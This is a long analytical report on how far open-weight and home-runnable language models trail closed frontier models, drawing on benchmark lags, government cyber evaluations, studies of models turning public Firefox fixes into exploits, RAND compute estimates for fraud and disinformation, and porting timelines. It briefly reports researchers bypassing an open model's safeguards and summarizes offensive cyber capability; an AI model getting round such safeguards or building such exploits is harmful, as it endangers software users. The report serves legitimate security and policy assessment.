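An independent comparison in 2026 used nine public and eight private benchmarks to see how much this matters. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. For instance, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025, 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

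The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. Several testers protect their questions by running Chinese open-weight models through other hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. Some of the private tests are also not completely private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed developers' servers during testing. If that helped closed models, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. No benchmark covers every model, so the estimate also depends on judgements about which measurements to accept, and an AI model made most of them. These problems could explain part of the difference between public and private tests, but the difference is large, and Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

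The AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers an explanation in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). He says the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model can practise on, and that the laboratories behind them buy the same environments later at a steep discount. If somebody can build an environment that resembles a benchmark, the followers can keep up on that benchmark. Lambert expects them to have more trouble with accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the useful data is private.

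Lambert also thinks Chinese laboratories pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind, but considers it naive to attribute their results to this alone. Lambert writes that their models really are strong, though users notice weaknesses, such as having to restart long jobs more often.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a similar experience. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on benchmarks they had chosen themselves. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

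### Unreleased models, moving targets and uneven skills

All of these lags start when a closed model is released, so they leave out the time between the end of training and release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. This earlier period gives a government extra time to prepare only if the company tells it what the model can do.

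Safeguards can also hide some of a closed model's ability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, a safety mechanism sent about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly scientific questions, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still came first, but its score includes the weaker model's answers, which makes that score a little easier for an open-weight model to match.

Open models can be well behind the best closed ones even when the lag is short. In yaroslavvb's data, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a closed model from March, while Fable 5 scored 60. The lag also covers only levels that an open model has already reached. Nobody could measure the lag for Fable 5's level until an open model matched it, and in July Kimi K3 was still about five points short on the ECI. Published lags can therefore look reassuring for months after a closed laboratory makes an unusually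 large advance.

A single index also hides large differences between skills. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on that date. The title was mostly a joke. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 measures from the same company, and the average lag was almost constant at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two months behind on coding, but had fallen somewhat further behind on most other measures. The predicted date has now passed. Epoch AI still put open-weight models six or seven months behind in two comparisons from September and October 2026, one on furniture assembly and one on cyber skills.

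The differences between skills are probably larger for home-sized models. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy on its factual-knowledge test depends strongly on the size of an open-weight model, which agrees with Li's results. A single consumer lag therefore cannot describe both reasoning and factual knowledge.

### The consumer lag in 2026

Epoch AI had not repeated its consumer-hardware study by the end of October 2026, according to its list of work on open models. Its estimate of a six-to-twelve-month delay therefore dates from August 2025, before leading open models grew to several trillion parameters.

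Epoch AI's ECI scores from the summer of 2026 include a few models small enough to run at home, which allows a rough update. The table uses the same calculation as before, with the stricter rule that a tie does not count.

| Model | Fits an RTX 5090 | Release of weights | ECI | First frontier model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | no | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
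| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 5 August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 7.6 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 2 April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15.5 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | yes | 14 April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 11.9 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | no | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | no | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.7 months |

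On this scale, the best home-sized model listed in April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, was a year behind the frontier, at the top of the 2025 range. The 90 percent interval for its score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months.

The consumer lag was about four months longer than the open-weight lag in the summer of 2025 and about seven months longer in April 2026, but this apparent increase depends on a small difference in one score. gpt-oss-20b beat o1-mini by less than 0.2 points. If it had scored slightly lower, o1-mini would have been the first frontier model to reach its score, the 2025 consumer lag would have been 10.7 months, and the increase would disappear. However, EXAONE 4.0 and Qwen3 30B-A3B beat gpt-oss-20b on most measures in the 2025 study but have no ECI score here. Including them might have made the 2025 consumer lag shorter and the increase larger.

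The gap in points is less sensitive to such small differences in score. The best home-sized model was 8 points below the best open-weight model in August 2025 and 6 points below it in April 2026, so by this measure the gap had not widened by then. Kimi K3 widened it to 12 points in July, equal to more than ten months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Some of that increase reflects the passage of time, because the list has no later model that clearly fits on a gaming card. It is too early to call the change lasting, though one would expect a leading model with 2.8 trillion parameters to cause such a gap.

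The lag may be shorter than a year for the best small models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released on 22 April 2026, has no score in the ECI list. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives it 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 43 for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and 39 for Gemma 4 31B. It was one point behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal web page, lists Qwen3.6 27B at 88 percent on GPQA-Diamond. No frontier model in Epoch AI's August 2025 table scored above 87, so on that test the lag would be less than nine months. The GPQA-Diamond comparison is weak evidence, because the 88 percent figure comes from one hobbyist's page and scores on this public test were already bunching near the top.

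The ECI scores can also be used to test the densing law, which implied that a home card could match Kimi K2 after about 15 months. Gemma 4 31B passed Kimi K2's score in less than nine months. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the same formula gives 13 months, and Gemma 4 31B passed its score after a little over 14. R1 is the fairer comparison because it writes out its reasoning before answering, as the newer small models do and the original Kimi K2 did not. Two cases are too few to confirm the law, but the formula gives delays of roughly the right length.

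### Projections

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the field's history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the researchers' own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it, a drop of about 30% from 8.5 months rather than half. Three eras are also very few to draw a trend from. Because the method measures the time to match the model that opens an era, it gives little information about the wait for the best model at its end.

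*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* makes a more ambitious projection for the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, an expensive machine closer to a workstation than to an ordinary laptop. The best model's index score rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. The article extrapolates to "roughly 75" by May 2027, but that rate of doubling would give about 102 on a scale that ends at 100. The score cannot keep doubling, and the company that publishes the index changes its contents from time to time, so the trend is weak evidence of what scores will be in 2027.

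Osman forecasts that a model running on an RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027 counting from mid-2026. A closed model first reached that level in November 2025 on the ECI, or in March 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index. The forecast therefore implies a consumer lag of 21 to 25 months, about twice the lag in the April 2026 scores. Fitting a model's ability to work through long tasks on one card may well take longer than matching its benchmark scores, but the forecast is one person's estimate.

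The longest of these projections is for ordinary laptops. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects that by 2029, about three years after Fable 5's release, a model that matches it on benchmarks will run in 16 GB of memory on a laptop that costs about $1,000. This assumes that past trends in model ability continue and that open-weight models stay about four months behind on benchmarks. Pateder expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

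Pateder calls the estimate conservative because it assumes no improvement in laptops. That assumption may make it only slightly more conservative, since the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB through three generations of chips. The bigger difficulty is factual knowledge. Fable 5 leads Artificial Analysis's knowledge test mainly because it answers more questions correctly, and a model small enough for 16 GB has little room for the facts needed to do that.

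## Tests of cyber skills and estimates of misuse on cheap hardware

The lag differs from one skill to another, so governments and researchers test some dangerous skills separately. Hacking is fairly easy to test, because a model either gets into a practice system or it doesn't. People who maintain software can also use a model with this skill to find flaws in their code before attackers do.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

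Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models of similar skill.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws or breaking cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The result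 for the hardest level is the least certain, because each of its eight tasks counts for more than 12 percentage points.

The institute also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release.

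The headline estimate of four to seven months therefore combines two results for GLM-5.2, a lag of four months on short tasks and seven on the networks, and is not a margin of error. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it used internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the lag has narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

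| Job | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

The prices per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which are probably the easier ones. A cheap run on the network is also worth less if the model gets stuck early. Still, $85 would pay for about 70 runs of V4-Pro, so an attacker could tolerate a low success rate as long as it was above zero.

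AISI lists several limits in its tests. It did not tune its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalls on a network, the result doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or could not keep a long job going. The networks also had no active defenders or defensive software, which a well-run company would have. The results cover only cyber skills, so they can't be used to infer a lag for biology or persuasion.

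### Why other tests give different answers

Several later or separate estimates fall in a similar range. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, scored models on a cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Jack Clark's newsletter, in a copy on 4o4-ai, describes a study that rated models by how long their tasks take human experts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) used three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

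| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models of similar skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |
| Study on 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | the closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
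| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 5 months |

A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, seems to contradict these figures. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The evaluation also used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models 76 percent. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

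The joint evaluation measured a gap in capability, while the other studies measured a gap in time, which explains most of the contradiction. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on "The Last Ones", and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had averaged 22. Kimi K3's 17 steps fall between the two, so Mythos Preview was the first closed model to get at least that far, three to four months before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Kimi K3 was far below the best American models because those models had improved unusually fast that spring.

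The measured lag also depends on which skill is tested. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8 on CyberGym) but well behind at exploiting flaws (54.4 percent against 78.0 on ExploitBench). An index made up mostly of flaw-finding tests would show hardly any lag between these two models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that models differ most on the hardest work. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified success on the most difficult set of challenges.

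Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, while the strongest publicly available closed models did so in six or seven. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to pass each step about 93 percent of the time to finish one run in ten, and about 98.7 percent of the time to finish six or seven. But the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so the average number of steps completed probably understates the difference between a model that stops halfway and one that finishes.

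The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much better on general benchmarks than on hacking. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about exploits. Nobody has tested this explanation. Even if it is right, the filters offer little protection, because a developer can train the missing skill directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3 by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

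### The preparation window in 2026

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Everyone else benefits only if those defenders fix software that both groups use.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access, compared with about 30 a month over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

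The end of the window is harder to date. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say it closed with GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. If so, the window lasted less than five months. However, Fasano and colleagues claim only that GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

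Epoch AI's index doesn't settle when open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. It puts GLM-5.3 at the frontier level of six to seven months earlier. Counted from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that is February at the latest, before Mythos Preview. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* in late October, describe the same result as the level of "6-7 months ago", which would mean March or April. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's new networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as its predecessor, open-weight models took anywhere from under five months to about seven to match Mythos Preview's abilities.

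In July, AISI had said that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in April. Open models did make that jump, and took no longer to catch up than before. The December page says that the lag has "broadly held" while the abilities of models anyone can download have grown. The danger can grow even if the lag stays constant, since a model five months behind in late 2026 can do much more damage than one five months behind in 2025.

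Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the window slightly. The company also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking, even after those models are released. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards built into Z.ai's model in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts.

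### Exploits for fixes that users don't have yet

Finding a flaw protects users only after the developer has written a fix and they have installed it. In open-source software, the fix is often public before the update goes out, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Security researchers call the time between the fix becoming public and the update going out the patch gap. Until recently, few attackers had the time and expertise to exploit it.

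Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI then ran a similar test on an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. They gave it only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have read files from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of those versions, even if they clicked on nothing.

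Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours and needed 12 in its fastest attempt. No provider's safeguards intervened. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The first attacker to try this would therefore pay more than $1,000, but later attackers could reuse most of the work.

Two results limit how far the study's findings generalise. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the team spent about $100,000 on that as well. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. They expect similar attacks to be harder from now on. The results also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted successes per fix, while Epoch AI needed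 only one working attack per version.

The 12 to 48 hours needed to build an exploit from a public fix matters most to software makers. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public the day after one release and ships with the next, users wait six days for it, which leaves an attacker at least four days to use the exploit. People who put off updating are exposed for longer. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing together several fixes that an attacker could combine. These measures shorten the gap however the models develop. Keeping source code closed protects software less than it used to, since Mythos Preview also built full exploits from 8 of 21 Windows fixes.

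### How much computing fraud and disinformation need

Hacking a browser takes a very capable model, but many other harms, such as writing fraudulent emails or cloning a voice, may not. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that policy has concentrated on models that need a lot of computing power and neglected those that don't.

The paper first measures how fast models of a given ability are shrinking. Puri collected scores and sizes for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. At each date, Puri took the models that had beaten a given average score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored 52 percent, so 35 percent was a moderate score.

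This is close to the twelvefold yearly fall that Xiao and colleagues found, but it measures something slightly different. The size that a quarter of the models fall below depends on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good small model, that size drops even though nobody has made a smaller model that reaches the score. Puri found similar trends on each of the six benchmarks separately, so a quirk of one test probably doesn't explain the result, but the choice of uploads still could.

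Puri then estimated the computing needed for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case:

- email fraud on the scale of the 2015 attack on the network company Ubiquiti, which lost more than $46 million
- about 100,000 fake nude images, after the DeepNude app of 2019
- telephone fraud with a cloned voice that answers in real time
- disinformation on the scale of a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted some 65,000 tweets about Brexit

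Puri ran small text, image and audio models on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured the operations and memory traffic for each piece of output. Puri then varied the size of the campaign and the model at random within set ranges, took the middle 95 percent of the results, and widened that range tenfold in both directions to allow for unknowns. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could handle most of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper ends.

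Most people wouldn't call either chip consumer hardware, but the conclusion also holds for a gaming card such as the RTX 5090, which reads memory about twice as fast as either chip. Puri's disinformation campaign needs at most 10 million tokens of text. A 32-billion-parameter model on that card could produce them in about 25 hours, and the original campaign lasted two weeks.

### Ordinary business use against misuse

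Puri argues against lowering the amount of computing at which government rules begin to apply, even if harmful campaigns need so little. Puri estimates the computing behind five ordinary uses of AI and reports that each needs more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a lower threshold would affect legitimate users first.

The paper's own numbers don't support a claim that strong. Producing text takes roughly:

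operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For the disinformation campaign, Puri assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. The computation required ranges from 10,000 trillion operations (2 × 2 billion parameters × 2.5 million tokens) to 600,000 trillion (2 × 30 billion parameters × 10 million tokens). The table compares these totals with Puri's estimates for the five ordinary uses.

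| Use | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day's email for fraud at a 1,000-person company | 100 to 1,000 |
| Disinformation campaign, calculated from Puri's inputs | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
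| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

Only the recommendation system clearly needs more computation than the campaign. Automated driving and protein research overlap with the campaign's range, and the call centre and email screening need much less. The paper also miscounts the email tokens as 800,000, when 1,000 employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, makes 10 million. Correcting this raises email screening to about 10,000 trillion operations, the bottom of the campaign's range.

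A weaker version of the argument still holds. A limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also catch protein research and the training of recommendation systems, so computing power is a poor way to tell harmful use from harmless. A more basic problem is that the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to training a model, while these campaigns only run models that are already trained. Even the largest version of the disinformation campaign uses about 17 million times fewer operations than the threshold. Regulators could not enforce a limit that low, because the work can be done on a home computer.

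Puri considers several alternatives, including testing models for dangerous abilities, using AI for defence, marking AI-generated content, and making institutions and the public harder to deceive. All have weaknesses. For example, a phone script for fraud can look much like one for ordinary marketing, so a filter that checks only the text will have difficulty distinguishing them.

### What connects the tests to misuse at home

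Neither the cyber tests nor the RAND paper supports the idea that anyone with a gaming computer will soon be able to do what Mythos Preview did. The cyber tests show that advanced hacking skills reach downloadable models within about half a year, but those models are far too big for a home machine. Kimi K3 would need 49 gaming cards. The RAND paper covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which do fit on a home machine, but it measures how much output they can produce and doesn't test whether that output would work.

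Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. A post on jyn.dev argues that just about anyone with some savings could run it day and night and use it for attacks. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 160 GB, which fills the memory of five RTX 5090s and leaves none for the conversation. Six cards would cost around $12,000. A criminal group and some individuals could afford that, but it is workstation hardware. The Firefox results come from the full GLM-5.3, so they don't show that Flash could do the same.

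Owning the hardware may not matter much for this kind of attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, and about $1,000 of rented computing was enough. For hacking, the open-weight lag is therefore a better guide than the consumer lag to when attackers get an ability. A hosting company can still cut a renter off, although none did so here.

For fraud and disinformation, the missing evidence is about the quality of what small models produce. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and others in which people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60 percent of the time. These are good reasons to think small models can produce convincing pieces of content. The evidence on targeted fraudulent emails is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model.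 Puri extends it to small open models because some of them have since passed Claude 3.5 in a general ranking. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out fraud or disinformation campaigns.

Other steps may be harder than producing the content. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already controls accounts inside the company. A disinformation network needs thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't delete, and a fraudster needs somewhere to send the money. Cheaper text doesn't directly help with any of this. Puri cites large real losses, such as $2.9 billion from business email fraud in the United States in 2023, but that figure covers all such fraud, with or without AI. As Puri says, reports of attacks rarely disclose which model the attackers used.

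The same gap exists between hacking ability and actual attacks. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in September 2026, six weeks before the Firefox study came out, that attackers clearly use AI to improve fraudulent messages and copy websites, but that there had been no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) guesses that criminals don't need new flaws while so many organisations leave old ones unfixed for years. That could change if AI gets good enough to carry out a whole attack, and Sanabria expects criminals would then adopt it quickly.

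## How long each step took in past releases

The programmers who adapt models to home computers mostly work in public, so anyone can look up the day a port (a converted version of a released model) first worked. The table lists that date for six releases, along with the dates the model was announced and its weights were published. DeepSeek R1 has two rows because the full model and the six distilled models released with it need very different machines.

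| Release | Announced | Weights available | First port to commodity hardware | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | to approved researchers at first; leaked 3 March | 10 March 2023 | a laptop, for the smallest version |
| DeepSeek R1, full model | 20 January 2025 | same day | 27 January, but very slow on a home machine | 131 GB for the smallest early port |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled models | 20 January 2025 | same day | same day | a laptop or a gaming card, depending on the size |
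| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | same day | same day | 16 GB of memory |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 2 April 2026 | same day | same day | a phone with 8 or 12 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | none at a usable speed; a server port worked on 28 July | 610 GB for the smallest port |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | same day | same day | a gaming card with 24 GB |

The table is better evidence of how fast porting can go than of how long it usually takes, because these releases are not a random sample. They are well documented because many people wanted them, and in several cases the developer had built the model for home machines and helped with the porting. An obscure model might wait weeks for a port, and a model that nobody ported would have no porting date to include.

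### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted a link to download them on the message board 4chan. People had been running the image generator Stable Diffusion at home since the previous August, but Meta had written its LLaMA code for data-centre graphics cards. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a small program that ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a MacBook with each weight stored in four bits. He warned that he had written it in one evening and that it might not be correct.

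The port came seven days after the leak and two weeks after the announcement. Within days, other people had the model running on smaller machines, including a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, with 4 GB of memory. The model worked on the Pi but was too slow to be useful. It needed about ten seconds per token, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens would have taken over 15 minutes.

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It took nearly three years for someone to train a model of that ability small enough for a laptop. Meta reported that this model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, did better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Porting it took one more week. Most of the consumer lag comes from waiting for such a model, so faster porting would shorten the lag very little.

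### From published weights to a running model

llama.cpp soon became the base for most home software, and later ports needed much less new work. A developer now usually uploads the weights to Hugging Face in a standard format, with a configuration file that describes the network's design. A script that comes with llama.cpp turns these into a GGUF file, a format that the project introduced in August 2023. Besides the weights, a GGUF file holds the vocabulary, the settings and the chat template, which is the pattern of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Another tool quantizes the file, and whoever made it uploads several sizes for different machines.

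Volunteers do much of this, along with companies such as Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of new models. Home users can then download a GGUF file and run it with almost no setup, using free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Volunteers also convert new models for MLX, Apple's software library for the chips in its computers.

Anyone can follow these steps once llama.cpp supports the model's design, which is why DeepSeek R1 spread so quickly. R1 had the same design as DeepSeek's V3, which llama.cpp had supported since 4 January 2025, more than two weeks before R1 came out. The distilled models used the Qwen and Llama designs and needed at most a small change, so people were running them on laptops on the first day.

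The full R1 took up 720 GB. On 27 January Unsloth published a 131 GB version that stored most of the experts' weights in about 1.58 bits each. Rounding every weight that coarsely made the model repeat itself endlessly or write gibberish, so Unsloth kept the parts that every token passes through at higher precision. On two H100 accelerators this version produced about 14 tokens a second for one user. A home computer could run it only by fetching many of the experts from disk, which was far slower.

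Models may also take over some of the remaining labour. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) demonstrates Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, setting itself up on a computer. Connected to an agent program, the model inspects the computer, finds or makes a suitable four-bit file of itself, starts llama.cpp and checks that the answers make sense. This automates only the routine part of the port, because it relies on a conversion script that people had already adapted to the model.

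### Ports prepared before launch

A developer who wants people to run a model at home can give the tool makers access before launch. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by working with llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and gpt-oss-20b ran in all three on the day of the announcement. OpenAI had also stored most of the weights at about four bits each, so the download was about 13 GB and users didn't have to shrink it to fit a 16 GB machine.

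Google arranged even wider support for Gemma 4. Its announcement, *Gemma 4*, lists more than a dozen tools that supported the release from the first day, including llama.cpp, MLX, Ollama and LM Studio. Google also worked with its Pixel team and the phone-chip makers Qualcomm and MediaTek on the two phone-sized models, E2B and E4B. Users could try both models at launch in a Google app, AI Edge Gallery.

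On launch day, 2 April, the programmer ngxson proposed adding Gemma 4 support to llama.cpp under a title about repairing a file converter, merged the change the same day, and renamed it to mention Gemma 4 (ngxson, 2026, *model: support gemma 4*). The latest official build of llama.cpp slightly predated the change and could not open the new files. Unsloth switched its installer to the unreleased code, then switched back the same day when build b8637 came out with Gemma 4 support.

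Even so, not all of the first ports worked. Willison (2026) tried all four Gemma 4 models on a laptop on launch day. The E2B, E4B and 26-billion-parameter models worked, from files of 4.4, 6.3 and 18 GB, but the port of the 31-billion-parameter model responded to every prompt by repeating the same line of dashes. Willison also found no way to use the small models' audio input locally, because llama.cpp's first Gemma 4 support did not include it.

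By 7 April programmers had merged seven more fixes for Gemma 4, including fixes to the chat template and to how llama.cpp splits text into tokens. pwilkin (2026) then submitted another, *vocab: add gemma4 tokenizer tests*, described as "Yet Another Tokenizer Fix", which Gerganov approved on 9 April. On 11 April Unsloth, in *gemma 4 E4B it GGUF*, asked people to download its version of E4B again to get the fixes and Google's newest template. Audio took about as long, and a test of it by ngxson (2026), *mtmd: add gemma 4 test*, passed review on 12 April.

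The ports therefore took nine or ten days to stabilize, even though Google had planned for support on the first day. These errors are also hard for users to notice, because a model with a slightly wrong tokenizer or template still answers, but less well than it should. A user may conclude that the model itself is weak.

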